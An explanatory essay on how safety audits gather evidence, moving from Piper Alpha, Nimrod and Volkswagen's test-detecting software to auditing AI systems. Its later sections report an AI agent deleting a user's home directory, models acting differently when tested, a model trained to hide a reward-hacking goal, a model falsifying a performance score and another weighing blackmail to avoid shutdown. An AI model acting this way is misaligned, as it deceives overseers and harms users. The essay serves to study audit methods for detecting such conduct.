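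Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with mathematical arguments and worked examples. They do not report the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway called for, so it is still unknown whether systems that score 95% turn out to be safe more often than those that score 85%. They present the calculation as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. An auditor could use it to see how much her conclusion about the assistant depends on the logging software. The 94% in the worked example would still be a summary of her assumptions, so she shouldn't report it as a measured probability that users' files are safe.

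## What accident inquiries and studies show about safety audits

When a system fails after an audit, investigators can compare what the auditors believed with what was true. Public inquiries did this for the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Nimrod patrol aircraft, and American regulators did it for Volkswagen's diesel cars. On Piper Alpha, the people responsible for safety relied mostly on what others told them, or on not having been told of any problems. Those assessing the Nimrod relied on old documents and a long flying record, and those assessing the cars relied on accurate laboratory measurements.

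### Piper Alpha

The oil company Occidental ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the platform and killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the public inquiry that the Scottish judge Lord Cullen completed in 1990. The most likely cause was that the crew restarted a pump after maintenance without knowing that its relief valve was away for servicing. Somebody had loosely fitted a blank plate over the gap, where the crew could not easily see it from the pump. Light hydrocarbons leaked out and caught fire.

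A permit-to-work system is meant to prevent this. Workers get a written permit before maintenance starts, and operators should not restart the equipment until the permit is closed. The pump and its relief valve had separate permits that did not refer to each other, and the platform's staff had probably filed them in different rooms. The control room operators knew only about the pump's permit. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift change, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about it.

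Occidental had a form of internal audit for the permits. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems. The managers did not review the system independently. Since they heard nothing to the contrary, they assumed that they "knew that things were going all right". This was an inference from silence, which is weak evidence if workers rarely report trouble to their managers.

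Some bad news had reached the company. A senior maintenance technician had taken his concerns about permits to corporate headquarters earlier that year. Occidental had also pleaded guilty in a case about a worker's death, which a permit problem had helped to cause. In a later article, Cullen described an accident in which the night shift had improvised a lifting job without an additional permit and with too little information from the day shift. The report by the company's board of inquiry did not examine how well the shifts handed over to each other.

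Direct observation would have revealed more. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results, and an auditor could have found these gaps by reading a week's permits. Operators often signed off jobs without visiting the site, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk when they should have handed them over in person. An auditor could have discovered both habits by following a few permits through a shift. One survivor told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes found nobody in the control room to sign a permit, so he went for coffee until an operator came back. Cullen concluded that the staff ran the system "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

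Government inspectors visited the platform regularly and found a number of deficiencies, for some of which Occidental was successfully prosecuted, according to the ministerial statement in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates. But Cullen thought the regime put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. He also considered the inspections of June 1987 and June 1988 superficial, as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. The second took place only weeks before the disaster. An inspector on a short visit can see the condition of the equipment that day, but she would have to watch several shifts or read many permits to notice habitual carelessness with permits.

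The industry's own audits had a similar gap. *Safety Auditing in the Offshore Industry* (Wallace, 1990) described technical audits about every five years, in which engineers compared equipment with design standards, and annual audits of whether sites met the company's safety programme. A platform could satisfy both audits even if its supervisors left permits on a desk.

Interviews with Occidental's senior managers would probably have reassured an auditor. Blackmore (1995), in a paper on how Britain's offshore regulator later audited senior managers, quotes Cullen's verdict that they "said and believed all the right things" but did not make sure that people carried out the necessary actions. They were honest witnesses with poor access to the facts. Blackmore judges management by whether there is a clear link between the decision makers and the realities of the worksite. To test for that link,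 an auditor can ask a manager how he would learn that people were ignoring permits, then check at the worksite whether he would.

Occidental did not always act on the good evidence it had, so better evidence would not have solved everything. When divers were in the water, the crew switched the diesel fire pumps to manual, so somebody had to reach the pumps to start them. A fire protection audit in 1983 had recommended ending this practice, but the crew kept doing it, and after the explosion nobody could get to the pumps. Many sprinklers would not have worked even with water. Tests in May 1988 had shown that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked. The company had known about the blockages since 1984, and its project to replace the pipes was behind schedule.

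Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that Cullen expected his inquiry to be about hardware but soon found that safety management was involved in every part of it. He recommended that each operator prepare a safety case for its installation, but having a safety case did not prevent the later fire on the Nimrod aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All fourteen people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ended in March 2005, after nearly four years and at a cost of more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

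The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to review the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. In his 2009 report, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

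The team had relied largely on documents. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the review called the work "archaeological" because the team dug up design data and other historical papers to show that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been looking for gaps in the aircraft's safety. A large archive will probably contain reassuring papers whether or not the aircraft is safe, so finding some is weak evidence. The archive could also contain evidence of danger, but the team was not looking for it. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

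The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A long record is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has a 10% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire. It has only about a 4% chance of avoiding such a loss for thirty years, so a clean record is good evidence against a danger that large. If the yearly chance is 3%, however, the fleet has a 40% chance of a clean record. The Nimrod's early years of flying also could not have tested later changes to its design. According to Risktec, the review traced the loss partly to flawed design changes made in 1969, 1979 and 1989. An AI developer that cites a year without complaints has the same problem if it changed its assistant several times in that year.

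QinetiQ should have provided independent corroboration. The review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but had given the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was properly complete. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The manufacturer, the ministry and an independent adviser all accepted the safety case, but their agreement added very little evidence because the adviser had relied on the manufacturer's word.

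Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, blamed a culture of "paper safety". He listed faults including great length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that examined only the process. Such an audit can establish that a team held its meetings and completed its forms, but the team may still have overlooked a fire hazard. He had recommended that safety cases become "risk cases". The new name directs writers towards what could go wrong, though it may not change much by itself.

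### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators tested new cars for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants in exhaust gas, by driving them on rollers in a laboratory to a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. The measurements were accurate, so regulators had directly observed that the cars met the limit on the rollers. But people breathe the exhaust from cars on the road, and regulators had to infer that the cars would behave similarly there.

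In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around California for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Their 2014 report compared the cars' emissions on five routes with the American limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW X5, was generally at or below the limit on the road.

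The BMW's result made the other two more convincing. If all three cars had exceeded the limit, the cause might have been faulty measuring equipment or unreasonably demanding routes. Because the BMW did well with the same method, those explanations were much less likely. Three cars are too few to represent an industry, but they were enough to refute the assumption that passing the laboratory test meant low emissions on the road.

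The road tests did not show why the two Volkswagens had such high emissions. When regulators asked, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The state and federal regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the emissions. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested. Like the earlier explanations, this admission was testimony, but it was more credible because it did the company enormous harm.

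According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car being tested on rollers, for instance, can cover miles without anyone turning the wheel. When the software detected a test, it turned on the full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software.

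A car with this software was almost certain to pass on the rollers, so passing, even a hundred times, would not help to distinguish it from a clean car. The West Virginia researchers got a different result because they changed the conditions that the software used to recognise a test. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, though not necessarily because anyone programmed them to.

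The case also shows that an audit is much harder when the company being audited is trying to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. They could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and put the best current practice at the lowest level. If they are right, a developer that tried as hard as Volkswagen did to deceive its auditors could well succeed.

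### What studies of many audits found

Famous cases may be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many accidents. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators wrote what an audit could have done but did not. An example would be the remark that an audit could have discovered the blocked sprinklers if the auditors had tested them. From these statements they worked out how investigators think an audit should function, and coded the ways in which real audits fell short. They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

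- auditors misjudged how important a threat was;
- audits did not lead to timely action while known problems got worse;
- people were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit;
- auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed the threats while praising the organisation's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It can leave an organisation worse off than having no audit, because managers who might otherwise have worried feel reassured by the report.

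The groups call for different remedies. Gyenes, in a paper for a process safety conference, contrasts two accidents. Before one, studies had identified problems and managers had heard about them, but nobody followed up. Before the other, at a chemical plant, an internal and an external audit both missed flaws in how the plant identified its hazards. More skilled auditors might have helped the chemical plant, but in the other case the managers already knew about the problems.

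Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give assurance where none is warranted. They see it in everyday safety work as well as in hindsight after accidents. An auditor can guard against it by asking, before she starts, which result would make her report that the system is unsafe. If she cannot name one, the audit will reassure people whether or not the system is safe.

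Researchers repeatedly complain that auditors spend their time on documents. In another paper, *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae ask whether audits evaluate daily, hazardous work or mostly deal with paperwork, and their subtitle answers that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". In Australia, Blewett and O'Keeffe had already argued in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) that auditing of health and safety management had become a ritual and should at least be treated with caution. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could likewise become a "checkbox exercise".

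The complaint is fair, but some findings about paperwork matter. A missing signature on a Piper Alpha permit was a sign that nobody had checked the job. Similarly, if an auditor finds a deletion in an AI assistant's log with no approval beside it, the assistant may have destroyed a customer's work. Adding a missing version number to the developer's policy on deletions, by contrast, will not protect anyone's files. A researcher who codes both findings as "paperwork" will overstate how much of the audit was wasted.

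The study of 44 reports also depends on what the investigators chose to write. They already knew which hazard had caused each accident, so they could easily say that an audit should have found it, whereas the auditors had to choose among hundreds of hazards beforehand. No one can test whether a better audit would have prevented the accident. An audit that found the fatal hazard might have changed nothing, as happened with Piper Alpha's fire pumps.

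### Whether audits reduce harm

Inquiries examine audits that preceded disasters, so they can show how audits fail but not how often. Suppose 100 plants each have a fault that will cause an explosion unless somebody fixes it. If auditors find 95 of the faults and managers fix them, five plants explode, and inquiries find that the audit missed the fault at all five. If auditors find only 20, the other 80 plants explode, and inquiries find the same at all 80. The audits look equally bad in the reports, although they prevented 95 explosions in one case and 20 in the other. Inquiry reports leave out the successful audits, just as Wald's data on bombers left out the planes that had been lost.

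Researchers have to compare organisations that had audits with similar ones that did not to find out whether audits work. National statistics are a poor substitute. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, notes that New Zealanders are twice as likely as Australians to be killed at work, and seven times as likely as people in the United Kingdom. The paper explores why auditing may not have had the intended effect. The figures suggest that auditing has not made New Zealand's workplaces as safe as those in the other two countries, but the countries also differ in their industries and laws, and New Zealand's death rate might have been even higher without audits.

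The best evidence that safety inspections help comes from workplaces chosen at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied random inspections by California's workplace safety regulator in dangerous industries. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the choice was random, the inspected workplaces were unlikely to have been safer to begin with. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

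Medicine has many more trials, but of a different kind of audit, in which doctors and nurses receive a summary of how their work compares with a standard. A 2012 Cochrane review by Ivers and colleagues covered 140 randomised trials. The share of cases in which staff followed the recommended practice typically rose by about 4 percentage points. The effect varied widely between trials, and better practice does not always reduce harm to patients.

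These results are encouraging, but they don't show that every kind of safety audit works. The Californian inspectors observed workplaces directly and could fine the owners, which gave the owners a reason to fix what the inspectors found. A consultant who only reads a company's procedures does neither. The study also measured ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count. Disasters like Piper Alpha are so rare that a trial would need a very large number of installations to show whether audits prevent them.

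AI auditing is too new to have much of a record of this kind. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of audit quality and publish the results. Such an analysis would be most useful if it included audits after which nothing went wrong. Researchers could then check, for example, how often auditors were wrong to accept the claim that an assistant doesn't delete users' files without permission.

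## Direct observation of AI systems: outputs, records and internals

In July 2026, a deployed AI agent deleted a user's files without permission. The investor Matt Shumer had given a cleanup task to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the day before. He reported that it erased most of his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's own files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, one part of the agent got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

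OpenAI looked into a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting user files. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the deletions most commonly happened when the agent had full access to the computer and ran without a sandbox to confine it to part of the machine. The model tried to make $HOME, which normally refers to the home directory, refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen even in this unprotected mode.

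The public learned all this from testimony. An auditor with access to the system could observe much of it herself by watching the assistant work, reading its logs and settings, measuring what happens inside the model, or rerunning the developer's tests.

### What each observation settles

| What the auditor observes | A claim this settles | The nearest claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant at work in her presence | It asked before deleting anything in this session | It asks in other sessions |
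| A transcript or log | The record contains a deletion command and no approval | The command ran, and the user had not approved it elsewhere |
| A configuration file | The file requires approval for deletions | The service that customers use applies this setting |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | This file is identical to the one the developer registered | Customers' requests go to this model |
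| Activations, the numbers the model computes as it works | These values occurred while it processed this request | The model was planning to delete the folder |
| The developer's test, rerun by the auditor | The test produced three failures when she ran it | The developer reported its own run honestly |

A language model only produces text. When an assistant deletes a file, the model writes a command, called a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out. The auditor needs the log of tool calls as well as the conversation, because an assistant might say it tidied a folder after issuing a command that deleted half the files in it. She should also check the disk, since a command in the log may have failed.

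If an auditor finds a deletion command with no approval before it, and the file is gone, she has shown that the assistant can delete files without permission. She can't show that it never will by reading transcripts without such deletions, however many she reads. The deletions that Sottiaux described typically involved full access, no sandbox and an attempt to set up a temporary folder. An auditor could read ten thousand accurate transcripts from sandboxed sessions without seeing that combination.

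Sottiaux said that the model "makes an honest mistake". A complete log of Shumer's session could show which command the model wrote, but whether the mistake was honest depends on how the model came to write that command. Anyone checking this has to infer it from the rest of the transcript or from the model's internals.

Configurations deserve more attention than they usually get, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its permissions, its filters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If a settings file reads "deletions require approval", the auditor can ask the running assistant to delete something and see whether the approval prompt appears. This shows whether the setting worked on that occasion.

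Rerunning a developer's test is a form of reperformance, a procedure used in financial auditing. Suppose a developer reports two unauthorised deletions in 1,000 trials, and an auditor gets nine when she runs the same 1,000 tasks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two results would rarely match exactly even if both were reported honestly. But if the underlying failure rate was the same in both runs, nine or more of the eleven failures would fall in her run only about 3% of the time. She therefore has good reason to ask whether the developer ran the test several times and reported the best result.

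If an auditor reruns a developer's test and gets the same result, she has learned that the test is repeatable, but any blind spot in the developer's scoring software affects both runs. She can partly address this by writing her own scoring software for the developer's tasks.

### How observation comes to depend on trust

If the developer chooses which transcripts an auditor reads, what the auditor can conclude about the other sessions depends on the selection method. Even an honest developer can supply an unrepresentative sample. For example, an engineer might export sessions from customers who agreed to share their data, and these customers may be less likely to let an agent work on valuable files.

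The developer also decided what to log. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model from audits of the systems around it. An audit of those systems can test whether the logs capture the relevant interactions, which is worth doing before anyone reads them for signs of misbehaviour. For example, an auditor could delete a few files by several methods and see which deletions appear in the logs.

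The model she tests may also differ from the one customers have. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI says it continually revises its models. The card's figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may vary slightly from those in earlier cards. One product name can therefore cover several slightly different models, and an auditor who repeats last year's test may get a different result even if nobody did anything wrong.

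Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in the system around a model that make an audit's results out of date, such as a new tool, a relaxed filter or the routing of some users' requests to a different model. They call a related mistake "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible product and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. GPT-5.6 is an example of how much the configuration can matter, because an entirely accurate audit of the sandboxed agent could still have missed how users lost their files.

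Findings about models go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues say these go out of date faster than findings about logging or governance, and cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover only one of about three major releases, even if no developer changed a model between releases.

An auditor may also have another AI system read the records, because there are too many for people to read. OpenAI reported on a simulation for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding program. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but someone who reads only the count has observed neither the transcripts nor the judgements behind the flags. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the flagging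 method may have missed more of what it did.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how summaries affect an investigation. The study had an AI agent investigate 56 models built with hidden behaviours. When the agent could read summaries of the 50 test conversations that an automated tool had picked as most concerning, it identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of its runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of those agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. For one model that became increasingly peppy during a conversation, the summaries described the behaviour accurately, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

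The summaries did help with some other behaviours, and the reader was an AI, so a human auditor might have used them better. She would still benefit from reading some of the original transcripts, including ones summarised as unremarkable, since anything the summarising system missed would be among them.

### Random samples, identity checks and tamper-evident logs

An auditor can draw transcripts at random instead of relying on the developer's selection. Suppose the assistant deletes something without permission in one session out of 1,000. If she draws 500 sessions, she has about a 39% chance of including at least one of these. With 3,000 sessions, the chance is about 95%. She has to draw from a complete list, which she can check against records that the logging team doesn't control, such as billing records.

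An auditor can check that the tested model is the deployed one by comparing a hash of its weights file with a hash of the file on the servers that answer customers. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so matching hashes mean the files are the same. The auditor needs access to both files and must also trust that the servers run the file they store.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to confirm that the deployed model matches the audited one. For example, auditors could give both systems the same few hundred prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. A clear difference shows that the systems aren't the same, but not whether the model or its configuration has changed. A match is weaker evidence, because two versions could answer all the prompts alike and still treat a home directory differently.

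Hashes can also reveal tampering with a log. In a common design, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. If somebody later edits an old entry, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the edit. This protects the entries the software recorded, but a developer could still configure the software not to log deletions.

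None of these remedies seems to have been routine at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues place all three at assurance levels above those of the best audits at the time. They thought that signatures and reruns of developers' tests could be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They suggested late 2027 for tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure, but were quite uncertain about that date. Random sampling is technically the easiest of the three, but it raises privacy problems because a developer has to let an outsider read its customers' sessions.

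### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The access that a developer gives an auditor limits which of these observations she can make. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main types of access and is an early full-length argument for the deeper ones.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with the file assistant |
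|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends inputs and sees outputs | Give it folders to tidy and watch |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close it came to choosing a deletion command |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for text that triggers a deletion |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Find out which kinds of deletion the developer never tested |

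Their main argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so without further assumptions a black-box auditor cannot rule out failures she hasn't found. Her choice of queries also affects what she finds. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Black-box access also prevents the auditor from examining parts of the system separately. Suppose a filter blocks the assistant's deletion commands. The auditor sees no deletions and cannot tell whether the model has stopped issuing such commands or the filter is catching them all. If the developer later relaxes the filter, a model that still issues them could cause deletions.

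White-box access mainly helps auditors search for failures. An auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would alter the model's output, and use it to find inputs that make the model fail. With images, this works much better than guessing. Text is harder because words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have methods for it too, and these often produce apparent gibberish that a human tester would never think to try. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a capability the developer tried to remove comes back.

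A black-box auditor can get some of the benefits of access to a model's weights by developing attacks on an open model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones. This weakens the argument that the auditor needs the closed model's weights, though an attack built on one model may not work on another.

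Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. For some questions, though, Google's example is sensible. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant deleted a file this morning will learn more from a brief check of its outputs and the disk than from a long study of its code.

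Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor could run white-box tests through a remote interface without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and to the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors. But designing a remote interface that is both secure and flexible was still an open problem. Brundage and colleagues report a trial by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected each side's secrets from the other. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial service.

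Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended the value of black-box access and called it the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and the auditor does not need to know how the system works. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee fails if the auditor's version has different settings from the customers' version. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since black-box access can be the minimum for an audit and still often be insufficient.

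Practice has changed slowly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, usually the same access as an ordinary user. A few collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access. Most assessments examined a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

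### What activations can show

White-box access lets an auditor observe a model's internals, but interpreting them is much harder. She can record the exact activations, which are long lists of numbers the model computes when it processes a request, and anyone with the same model and input can repeat the measurement. But the numbers have no labels, so she has to infer whether a pattern of activations represents "deletion", or whether the model intends something.

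Casper and colleagues give an example of what an auditor might gain from white-box access. Suppose she is worried that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, she could only collect conversations and look for signs of this. With white-box access, she could train a classifier, a simple program that sorts cases into groups, to tell from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently, which would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations. In practice, she can learn only that the classifiers she tried failed, and the information might be present in a form they couldn't detect.

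They also hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that certain failures do not exist, which black-box tests cannot easily do. Researchers had managed such analyses for simple tasks, but extending them to large models was an open problem. Until somebody solves it, white-box auditors will also find it difficult to show that a large model never fails in a particular way.

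### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden problem by planting one for them to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

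The exercise showed that an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. In a later exercise by another group, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can run the exercise thousands of times. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users even when they are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, and others from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

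The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI system counted the run as a success if any of the guesses described that behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box. One of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. The white-box tools helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but made the agent slightly worse than chat alone on models with the more effective training against confession.

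One white-box tool adjusted the model's activations in a direction that researchers had derived by comparing honest and dishonest answers. They had good grounds for labelling this direction "honesty", but the label was an inference, and the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

A more successful case involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one run out of 16 by chatting with the model, and in eight out of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features which people can try to label. The tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and its answers confirmed the bias. Using activations to decide what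 to ask about seems sensible for human auditors too, although two black-box tools did even better on this model, with 15 successes each.

These results suggest that white-box access does not by itself make an audit better, but they do not show that it is useless. The agent often misused its tools, and a more capable investigator might get more out of them. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features about the formats of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent never worked out what they meant.

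The rules were also generous, since nobody can tell a real auditor that one of her ten guesses is right. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model. Even so, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

### Words the model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers at Anthropic describe the Jacobian lens, a method for turning a model's activations into words. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, in a series of stages called layers. The activations are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. The last layer's list determines the next token.

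The researchers calculate how a small change to h at a middle layer would change the last layer's numbers, both for the same token and for later ones. They average the answer over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in h at the last layer / change in h at this layer)

To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J. They then apply W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

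readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The researchers average over many prompts to find the activation's general effect rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

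An auditor with white-box access can observe that "spider" is at the top of this list, but it is an interpretation to say that the model is thinking about spiders. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, illustrates the distinction with an experiment in which the model Claude silently picks a sport. The lens shows "Soccer" just before Claude names soccer, which Anthropic calls "just a correlation". The pattern might only reflect a choice that the model made elsewhere.

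The researchers tested this by replacing the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern. Claude then named rugby. In another test, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Making the same replacement of the "France" pattern with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

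These experiments are much better evidence than the readouts alone, because changing a pattern that merely reflected the computation would not change the answer. They support the claim that the pattern for "spider" has the role that the idea of a spider would have in working out the answer. They don't establish that every word in every readout has such a role.

### Validating an interpretation

Anthropic used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks the model probably intended to make the fake data look plausible. A log of the tool calls would be enough to establish that the model edited the file. The readout adds evidence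 about intent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often these words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but the model never threatened blackmail in this scenario. It sometimes did after researchers suppressed the patterns linked to evaluation awareness. The words may therefore reflect a real temptation or just recognition of an obvious plot. An auditor who took "blackmail" as proof of a plan would have been wrong about what the model would do.

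The likelihood ratio applies here as it does to any other evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "manipulation" appears in 60 of 100 sessions in which a model falsifies data and in 5 of 100 honest ones. Seeing the word then multiplies the odds of falsification by 12. If the honest sessions are instead about detecting fraud, and the word appears in 40 of them, the ratio is only 1.5. In one comparison of this type, Anthropic gave an ordinary request to a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, and "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the lens output. Nothing similar appeared for an unmodified model. An auditor would need many such comparisons to estimate how often the lens raises a false alarm.

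A convincing validation for the file assistant could start with a set of models, some trained to delete files without permission. Auditors who don't know which models these are would write down in advance which readouts count as a warning, then classify the models. The researchers would count misses and false alarms. The set should include models with different kinds of training, since AuditBench found that a tool can help with one kind and hinder with another. Swapping patterns, as with the spider, would test whether the patterns behind the warnings affect the deletions.

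Other people also need to be able to repeat the work. Anthropic released code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This helps outsiders check the method, but they can't apply it to Claude without white-box access. For the Opus 4.6 audit, they rely on Anthropic's testimony about what its researchers observed.

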